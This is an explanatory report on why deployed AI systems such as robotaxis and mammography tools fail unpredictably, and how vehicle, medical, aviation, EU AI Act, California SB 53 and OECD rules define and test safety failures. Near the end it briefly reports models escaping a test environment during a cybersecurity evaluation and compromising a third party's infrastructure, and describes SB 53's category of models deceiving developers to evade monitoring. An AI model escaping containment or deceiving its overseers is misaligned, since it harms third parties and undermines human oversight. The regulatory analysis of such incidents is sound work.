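# Unpredictable behaviour and errors in deployed AI systems: how regulators define and test safety

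## What a safety failure is and why AI systems fail unpredictably

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, read medical scans and work as software agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions through other software. Most contain a model that a computer has fitted to example data, whereas older software followed rules written by engineers. These systems sometimes do things their makers neither intended nor foresaw, often without any part breaking. For example, a robotaxi may stop in front of a fire engine, or a scan reader that did well in one hospital may raise false alarms in the next. A safety failure is system behaviour that causes harm or creates an unacceptable risk of it, whether or not any part has broken. Regulators have to decide what evidence would show that such failures are rare enough.

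"Rare enough" is the right standard, because no product is free of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The risk that remains after all protective measures is called residual risk, and a product can carry some and still be safe in the engineer's sense.

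### Six terms and one scanner

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The tool scores each image for how suspicious it looks, and if the score passes a threshold, the hospital calls the woman back for further tests. The maker chose the threshold using images from one model of scanner, but the hospital has a different model.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screenings from Britain's National Health Service. The system would have called back 6.3% of women whose images came from an older scanner and 10.9% of those whose images came from a newer model by the same manufacturer.

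*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, in this case a threshold that suits the wrong scanner. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a score above the threshold for a healthy woman. A *failure* is the event in which the service departs from correct service, which happens here when the tool flags her to the clinic for recall. Many errors never cause a failure. If her score had risen but stayed under the threshold, there would have been an error but no failure.

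The other three terms concern the world outside the system. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here a clinic that acts on a tool unsuited to its scanner. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. For example, a healthy woman may undergo a biopsy or, if the scores shift the other way, a tumour may grow until the next screening. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A needless call-back is fairly likely and usually mild, while a missed cancer is rarer and much worse, so counting failures alone is a poor measure of risk.

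The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault means that somebody has to decide whether the fault lay in the threshold, in the maker's choice of training images, or in the hospital's decision to use the tool with that scanner. Avižienis and colleagues say a service can fail either because it breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The mammography tool may have failed in the second way, complying with a specification that never mentioned the new scanner.

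### Three ways of being unsafe

The simplest way for a machine to become unsafe is for a part to break, as when a car's radar stops working. Another is for the software to depart from its specification, perhaps because a programmer typed "greater than" where the design called for "less than". ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, treats both as "malfunctioning behaviour", meaning that the system departs from its design intent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this assumes a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

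A car that has to interpret a street can violate a safety goal without any failure in the vehicle, because its equipment has limits. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), this problem emerged during the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, and a working group therefore wrote a companion standard, now ISO 21448. The standard covers functional insufficiencies, in which the system works as built but cannot handle the situation. The specification may not say what to do, or performance may fall short because a sensor's range is too short. Either kind of insufficiency stays hidden until particular circumstances, which the standard calls a triggering condition, expose it.

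Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The car's sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software could not handle a vehicle that bends. The software tracked the front half and ignored the back half, and the car drove into the back half.

The distinction between the second and third ways is less clear than the standards suggest. The bus crash was a departure from the specification if the specification was "track every vehicle", but a functional insufficiency if it listed types of vehicle and left out articulated buses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also objects, on practical grounds, that companies must now keep the paperwork for two separate frameworks consistent.

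Learned systems fail mostly in the third way because of how engineers make them. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, defines an AI model as something that generates predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, up to trillions of them, until its outputs fit the examples, so there is no written rule for recognising pedestrians that the software could break. The answer can be wrong even when the program that does the arithmetic has no bugs and the chip works properly, and engineers cannot find the fault by reading through the numbers. This reasoning is based on how learned systems are built rather than on accident counts, and they also suffer dead sensors and ordinary bugs.

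Existing safety standards only partly cover AI. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) places the insufficiencies of AI components within the scope of ISO 21448 and finds that ISO 26262 covers them poorly. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) observes that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, rather than from learning. A driving system made entirely of hand-written rules would also encounter the bending bus. In their view, the problems peculiar to AI are narrower and include the model's opacity, the adequacy of its training data and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

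### Where the unpredictability comes from

Several things can bring out a functional insufficiency, and in practice they overlap.

The most familiar cause of unpredictable failure is an input unlike the training data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review of six studies, includes an image-reading network that its developers tested on a new group of older trauma patients. The network caught 86% of true cases, about the same as the earlier 85%, but false alarms rose from 6 to 30 in every 100 healthy patients. A prostate-scan classifier in the same review performed only slightly worse at new sites.

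A slight change in a neural network's input can also produce a large change in its output. Nolte and colleagues attribute this to the same property that makes networks so useful, their ability to approximate almost any relation between input and output. For example, after a garage replaces and recalibrates a car's camera, the street looks the same to a person, but the network receives slightly different numbers and may classify an object differently. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) lists recalibration, signal noise and production tolerances among the everyday reasons why inputs in service differ from those in training.

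Sometimes a system pursues its goal well, but the goal leaves something out. A robotaxi that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is to avoid a crash. If it stops in front of an ambulance, it reduces the risk of a crash but raises another risk that its designers did not account for. Koopman and Widen write that emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later put the number at 74. None definitively led to injury, but delaying a fire crew is itself a risk.

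Many systems also behave differently from one run to the next. A language model typically picks each word at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same request can lead an agent to different actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1, because the score measures consistency and not competence.

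Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or surroundings that can degrade its performance. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues tried Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites, using a threshold they had set with data from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was marking 11.3% of women for call-back at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. These failures caused no harm because the system's readings did not affect anyone's care. The team raised the threshold, and the system's call-back rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

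Software updates can suddenly change how an AI system behaves. Makers of commercial mammography AI update their products regularly, and a version that is better on average may be worse on some images. When a hospital upgrades the software of its mammography machines, the images can change enough to shift the AI's call-back rate, even if the AI itself is unchanged. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any change to a model, prompt or connected tool calls for new tests of whatever it affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold.

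The last source is interaction with people and other systems. Pan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for maintenance workers. It retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, yet no single component appears to have failed. Drivers also create a hazard when they trust an assistance feature too much. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended widening the standard's definition of a hazard to include such cases, since they involve no malfunction.

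### Erratic outputs and steady failure rates

It may still be possible to measure the safety of such systems, because a system's failure rate can be predictable even when its individual outputs are not.

Suppose a tool misreads 1% of scans, and each misreading is independent of the others. Nobody can predict whether it will misread a particular scan. Over 10,000 scans, the expected number of misreadings is 100, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so roughly 95% of such batches will contain between 80 and 120. The total is therefore fairly predictable even though the individual errors are not. Avižienis and colleagues use a separate term, "dependability failure", for problems at the aggregate level, when individual failures over a period are too frequent or too severe.

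However, the calculation assumes, among other things, that conditions stay the same. Google's system had a call-back rate of between 6.1% and 6.4% (with 95% confidence) on the older scanner and between 10.0% and 11.8% on the newer one. The rate depends on both the tool and the scanner, so a hospital that changes its scanner can no longer rely on the old figure.

The assumption that failures are independent is more dangerous. If two agents check each other's work and each fails on 1% of tasks, both will fail on one task in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on one in 100 if they always fail on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. Robotaxis can also fail together. Koopman and Widen describe how a mobile phone network became overloaded during a concert and many robotaxis were then stranded on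 a street that was not involved in the concert.

A list of incidents yields a rate only if someone has also recorded the exposure, such as miles driven, hours worked or scans read. This rarely happens for AI systems, as Pan and colleagues complain.

Even when a system fails at a steady rate, users benefit from knowing which outputs to doubt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures how well an agent's confidence identifies these outputs by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent expressed more confidence in the success. If the score is high, a user can check the low-confidence outputs and accept the rest.

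### Four regulatory routes

How much of this a regulator sees, and when, depends on how the law lets a product onto the market.

Under *type approval*, a regulator must approve a product's design before the maker may sell the product. In the European Union, an authority examines a car's design and test results, and its approval covers every vehicle the maker builds to that design.

Medical devices in the United States generally need *authorisation before marketing*, although many low-risk devices are exempt. The maker of a scan-reading tool sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence about the tool for a stated use, and the agency decides whether the tool may be sold for that use.

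*Conformity assessment* is the European procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The EU applies it to medical devices and to the systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. The maker either does the assessment itself or goes to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Under the 2024 text of the Act, as reproduced on the website SpringLex, makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education, assess their own systems. The Act's assessment duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after technical standards and national assessment arrangements ran late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

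American carmakers *self-certify* their vehicles, declaring that they meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator acts afterwards if they do not. Owens, in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, written while he was deputy head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concedes that the standards cover a relatively small part of a vehicle. A general rule also says that no vehicle may present an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA can investigate suspected defects and require the maker to issue a recall. When Owens wrote, in early 2021, the agency had set no performance standards for automated driving systems because it considered the technology too immature for objective, repeatable tests. To regulate how a robotaxi drives, NHTSA therefore had to rely on the general rule and whatever it could learn from vehicles already on the road.

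## How laws and regulators define a safety failure

NHTSA relies on a general rule from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 that covers dangerous behaviour before it has hurt anybody. Under the European AI Act, by contrast, a serious incident requires actual harm, while aviation rules limit how often a dangerous condition may arise. The same software error can therefore be a safety failure under one law but not under another.

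### Defect and unreasonable risk

The 1966 Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents", and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. A defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". Because the list includes performance, a car can be defective even if no part has broken. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety-related defects.

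Congress set no numerical threshold for either term, so the courts interpreted them. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered wheels that had broken on General Motors pickup trucks, after the company blamed owners for overloading them. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, including failures from misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. A "significant" number only had to be more than trivial, and whether it was depended partly on how often comparable parts failed and how much the part mattered to safety. Two years later, in a case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, the same court explained that the Act was meant to prevent serious injuries, so the government need not wait for them to happen.

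Counting failures works better for wheels than for software, because wheels crack one at a time and a count shows whether the design is weak. All the robotaxis in a fleet may run the same software, so one well-documented mistake can show what every car would do in that situation, though the situation may be so rare that the risk is small. In 2016, NHTSA announced that it regards software as vehicle equipment and that its defect powers cover automated driving, but the announcement did not settle how many failures make a defect.

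A vehicle maker first decides for itself whether a safety defect exists. Once it determines that one does, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. If the maker finds no defect, NHTSA can still investigate and order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court. United Nations rules for automated driving instead compare the system with a competent and careful human driver.

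### Malfunctions that might happen again

Under the FDA's reporting rule for medical devices, a manufacturer has 30 days to report once it has information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

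The rule gives no probability for "likely". Under FDA guidance, a malfunction that has killed or seriously injured someone is presumed likely to do so again if it recurs. The presumption ends after two years without such harm, or earlier if the maker has data showing that the chance of further death or serious injury is remote.

A malfunction is a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and the specifications include every claim on the label. This definition is harder to apply to a tool that is right only most of the time. Suppose a mammography tool is labelled as finding 90 of every 100 cancers. When it misses one, it may still be meeting its specification. If a new scanner reduces the figure to 80, the tool no longer meets its specification, but a single missed tumour is not enough to reveal this. The missed tumour may be reportable even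 without a malfunction, because a device can also contribute to an injury through inadequate design.

Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but only makers and importers must report malfunctions. This is awkward for AI because the hospital is usually the first to notice when a tool starts flagging too many patients.

### Aviation's severity classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

Aviation regulators define unacceptable failure before an aircraft flies. The manufacturer lists the "failure conditions" that its systems could produce, meaning states of the aircraft that result from failures or errors, and assigns each to a class according to its worst effect. The more severe the class, the less often the condition may arise. For large passenger aircraft, American and European guidance gives these limits:

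| Class | Effect on the aircraft and the people in it | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million or less |
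| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause at most one such accident in 10 million flight hours. Regulators then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives each condition a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

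For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies three million hours a year in total. If one catastrophic condition were exactly at the limit, the fleet would experience it about once in 330 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would lose an aircraft to some system failure about every three years. The limit applies to each condition separately, so it is not the overall chance of a crash.

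The limit is also looser for small aircraft. Large aircraft must meet a second requirement, that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. Engineers control software mistakes through the rigour of the development process rather than by calculating their probability, so the limit does not specify how often a learned component may be wrong. Separate accident-investigation rules cover events in service. They define an incident as an occurrence short of an accident that "affects or could affect" safe operation, so a near miss counts.

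### The AI Act's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the European AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system, by malfunctioning or otherwise, "directly or indirectly" causes at least one of four harms: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that this year's amendments did not change this definition.

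Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the national authority that polices products on the market. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete report first.

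The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on this by August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's page still offered only the draft, so the draft's interpretations may change.

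The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the system's technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, so functional insufficiencies seem to count. Because the definition relies partly on the provider's own documentation, a provider that promises less has fewer shortfalls to report. The FDA's reliance on the label has the same weakness.

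The draft sets thresholds for some harms. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. An infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. The European Commission says this narrow reading is needed to keep authorities from receiving reports that require no action.

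After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft's examples include software updates and changes to log files. A company's natural response to a software failure is to release a fix quickly, so preserving the evidence may delay some repairs.

### What Article 73 leaves out

The duty to report is much narrower than the definition. Article 2(2) leaves AI in motor vehicles, aircraft and ships largely to the laws that already govern those products, so the reporting duty in Article 73 does not apply to it. The draft guidance gives machinery as an example of a product for which providers must report, but the European Union has since moved machinery to the excluded group.

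The AI Act's reporting rules only partly cover medical devices. Their makers report infringements of fundamental rights under the Act and injuries under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The older law is stricter about near misses, because it counts an incident as serious if it "might have led" to death or serious harm. If a scan reader nearly kills a patient, its maker must therefore report it under the Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act adds no further duty.

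Operators of power, water and other essential services already have to report disruptions under other EU laws. The European Commission concludes that for AI in these services, only infringements of fundamental rights require a report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. If an AI system permanently disabled an electricity substation, the event could meet the Act's definition of a serious incident without requiring an Article 73 report.

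It is also unclear whether the reporting duty has begun. The amendments that postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028 did not name Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the Act's rules. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, infers that reporting became mandatory on that day for AI in several kinds of regulated product. But a provider can hardly have duties as the maker of a high-risk system before the rules that classify it as high-risk apply. The amended Article 111 also supports a later start, because it exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the classification rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

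The Act does let authorities deal with danger before harm occurs. Article 79 requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 82, the authority can demand that a high-risk system be corrected even if it complies with every requirement. Under the Act, then, a compliant system can still be unsafe. However, the authority first has to learn of the danger, and providers need not report near misses.

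### Incidents with general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules because one model can be used in thousands of products. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for these models by July 2025.

In the EU the duty covers models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and their providers report to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the code's deadlines. They match Article 73's for deaths and infrastructure, but the code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (its internal numbers). Such a breach counts as a serious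 incident even if nobody is injured.

California followed in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
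- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

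Only the fourth item can apply when no harm has occurred. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Without that exclusion, developers who looked hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report.

Whether an incident must be reported can depend on the wording of these lists. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the event was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. It is less clear whether the event was reportable under SB 53. Without an injury or enormous damage, only the item on deception could apply, and lawyers would have to decide whether a test of hacking skill was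 "designed to elicit" what the models did.

Even when companies must report incidents, the regulator depends on what they include. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The OECD's incident and hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published non-binding definitions that give governments a common vocabulary. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly causes harm. The harms resemble the four in the AI Act, but also include violations of labour and intellectual property rights and harm to communities. A serious incident involves more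 severe forms of the same harms.

The OECD calls such events an AI hazard if they could plausibly lead to an incident but have not done so. In engineering, a hazard exists even when nothing goes wrong, as in the clinic with the mismatched scanner. An OECD hazard can be a particular event, and many such events would ordinarily be called near misses.

### One school bus under six definitions

Suppose a driverless taxi in an American city comes up behind a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. State law requires traffic to wait, but the taxi slows down and then drives past. No child is crossing, nobody is hurt, and every part of the car works.

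| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Does it set a number? | Who decides first? | The school bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle defect | No. A near miss can be evidence | No | The maker, then NHTSA and the courts | Applies. Possible safety defect and recall |
| FDA reportable event | No. A near miss counts if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure | No | The maker | Does not apply to cars |
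| Aviation failure condition | No. Engineers predict the effects in advance | Yes, up to one in a billion per flight hour | The manufacturer, subject to the regulator's agreement | Does not apply to cars |
| AI Act serious incident | Yes. A near miss does not count | Not in the Act | The provider | Does not apply. Vehicle law governs instead, even in Europe |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Yes, more than 50 people or $1 billion for catastrophic risk | The developer | Does not apply to a specialised driving system |
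| OECD incident or hazard | For an incident, yes. For a hazard, no | No | Whoever compiles the records | A hazard, which nobody has to report |

Only American vehicle law gives a regulator power over this event. The taxi has endangered children, and other cars with the same software may do the same. A single pass does not prove a defect, but repeated passes could. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, recalled its software over this behaviour in December 2025. NHTSA still might not hear about our taxi from its operator, because the agency's standing order on automated driving requires companies to report crashes, and there was no crash.

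The laws that do not apply to this event would classify it differently if they did. Passing the stopped bus would probably be reportable under the FDA's test, because a repeat with a child in the road could be fatal. An aviation engineer would also classify the failure by that possible death, perhaps as hazardous, and limit it to once in 10 million hours of driving. At that rate, a fleet driving a million hours a year would pass a stopped bus about once a decade. The event would not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

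If the taxi had broken a child's leg, the event would have counted as an incident rather than a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the operator would have had to report the crash to NHTSA. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would still not have applied, because the exclusion depends on the type of product, regardless of the injury.

### Disputed words

Companies have complained most about the AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the Act's definition. "Indirectly" is an obvious example, because almost any decision someone makes with software can indirectly lead to harm.

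Under the Commission's draft, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors.

The test narrows the term but is hard to apply to advice. To know whether the misreading caused the harm, an investigator has to judge whether the doctor would have missed the tumour anyway. The provider can report without settling that question, because it need only find a link reasonably likely, but two honest providers could still decide differently. The example is also an odd choice, because the Medical Device Regulation, not Article 73, would normally govern the report of that injury.

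The term "incident" is also used inconsistently. The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and its phrase "incident or malfunctioning" implies that a malfunction is not an incident, whereas under the Medical Device Regulation a malfunction is one kind of incident. The OECD describes an incident as an event, but the draft guidance suggests that in EU law an event is the occurrence and an incident is its concrete result. The European Commission replies that incidents and malfunctions should not be strictly separated, and that it has tried to align its reporting with the OECD's where possible.

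Totals of European serious incidents and FDA reports are not directly comparable, because every European serious incident involves harm, while the FDA reports could include many malfunctions that hurt nobody. The difference matters less to a company deciding whether to report serious harm, since both terms cover it.

Harms that involve several AI systems are a harder problem. Suppose one company's system ranks emergency calls from 1 to 5, with 1 the most urgent, and another company's system sends the ambulances but treats 5 as the most urgent. A caller with a heart attack gets a 1, waits an hour and dies. Each system worked as documented, and the mistake was in the connection between them, which a third company may have built.

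Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of "the AI system" to report, as though only one system were involved. But the Commission's causal test does not require a system to be the sole cause. The caller would probably have lived if either system's output had been absent, so both providers may have to report. Article 72 also requires providers to monitor how their systems interact with other AI systems where relevant.

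The defence is weaker if both systems fail independently. Suppose the first ranks the call too low and the second sends the ambulance to the wrong street, and either mistake alone would have been fatal. The caller would still have died if only one of the mistakes had been avoided, so on a strict reading neither caused the death. A lawyer could answer that the death would then have happened at a different time or in a different way, and so not "in its concrete form". But each provider has only its own logs, and may not know that the other system was involved. The OECD's definition avoids the problem by counting harm from "one or more AI systems", which is easier because it does not have to specify who is responsible for reporting.

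## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

A regulator that limits how often a product may fail needs a way to check that the product meets the limit. The obvious way is to run the product and count its failures. This works well for modest limits, but for very strict ones the test could take centuries. Engineers have therefore looked for other evidence to use alongside the count, or for proofs that could replace it.

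### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *d*. A trial can be a scan, a mile or an hour of flight. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − *d*, and if the trials are independent, it gets through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out luck, so they choose *n* to give a system this bad at most a small chance, *a*, of passing:

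(1 − *d*)ⁿ ≤ *a*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1/*a*) / −ln(1 − *d*). When *d* is small, −ln(1 − *d*) is almost exactly *d*, so the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln(1/*a*) / *d*

At 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the number of failure-free tests needed is roughly 3/*d*. For example, to show that a scan reader fails on at most one scan in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 scans without a failure, or about 4,600 at 99% confidence.

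Confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the system is good enough with 95% probability. The test also fails many acceptable systems. A system exactly at the limit fails 95% of the time, and one with a tenth of that failure rate still fails about a quarter of the time. If a single failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/*d* trials in total instead of 3/*d*.

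### Three billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion flight hours without a failure, according to the formula. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying without pause would need 34 years to log those hours.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail on one 10-hour mission in a billion. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first one failed.

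They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

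The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would. Testers also can't easily check independence at the level that matters. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than they would be for independent versions, but a century of testing would probably reveal none.

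Systems that receive inputs rarely are easier to test, because a laboratory can run the inputs one after another. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, while one receiving a single input a month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that the 16-day figure is optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

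Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for predicting a system's reliability when the only reason to trust it is its operating record. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

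### How many miles for a driverless car

Road deaths are more common than aircraft losses from system failures, so the amount of testing required is less extreme. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

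With 1,000 cars, the same test takes 15 months, so a large commercial fleet can overcome this practical obstacle. But by the time a fleet is that large, the public is already sharing the road with the cars being tested.

The figure of 275 million miles also applies only if no failures occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive, if some failures occur, to show that their failure rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. They used 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

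| Event, with the human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any event, to show a rate no worse than human drivers' | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column is much larger because the test has to distinguish two similar death rates. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 10 in either direction, so over a much shorter distance the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

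Even these figures depend on a fixed, known human rate. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that is as safe as human drivers in one decade may be less safe than they are in the next. Many injuries and crashes also go unreported. Still, the table suggests that observed crash rates can provide useful evidence about injury rates long before they can establish death rates.

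### What the calculation takes for granted

The trials have to resemble real use, because a failure rate applies to a system in a particular setting, such as the mammography tool on one model of scanner. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

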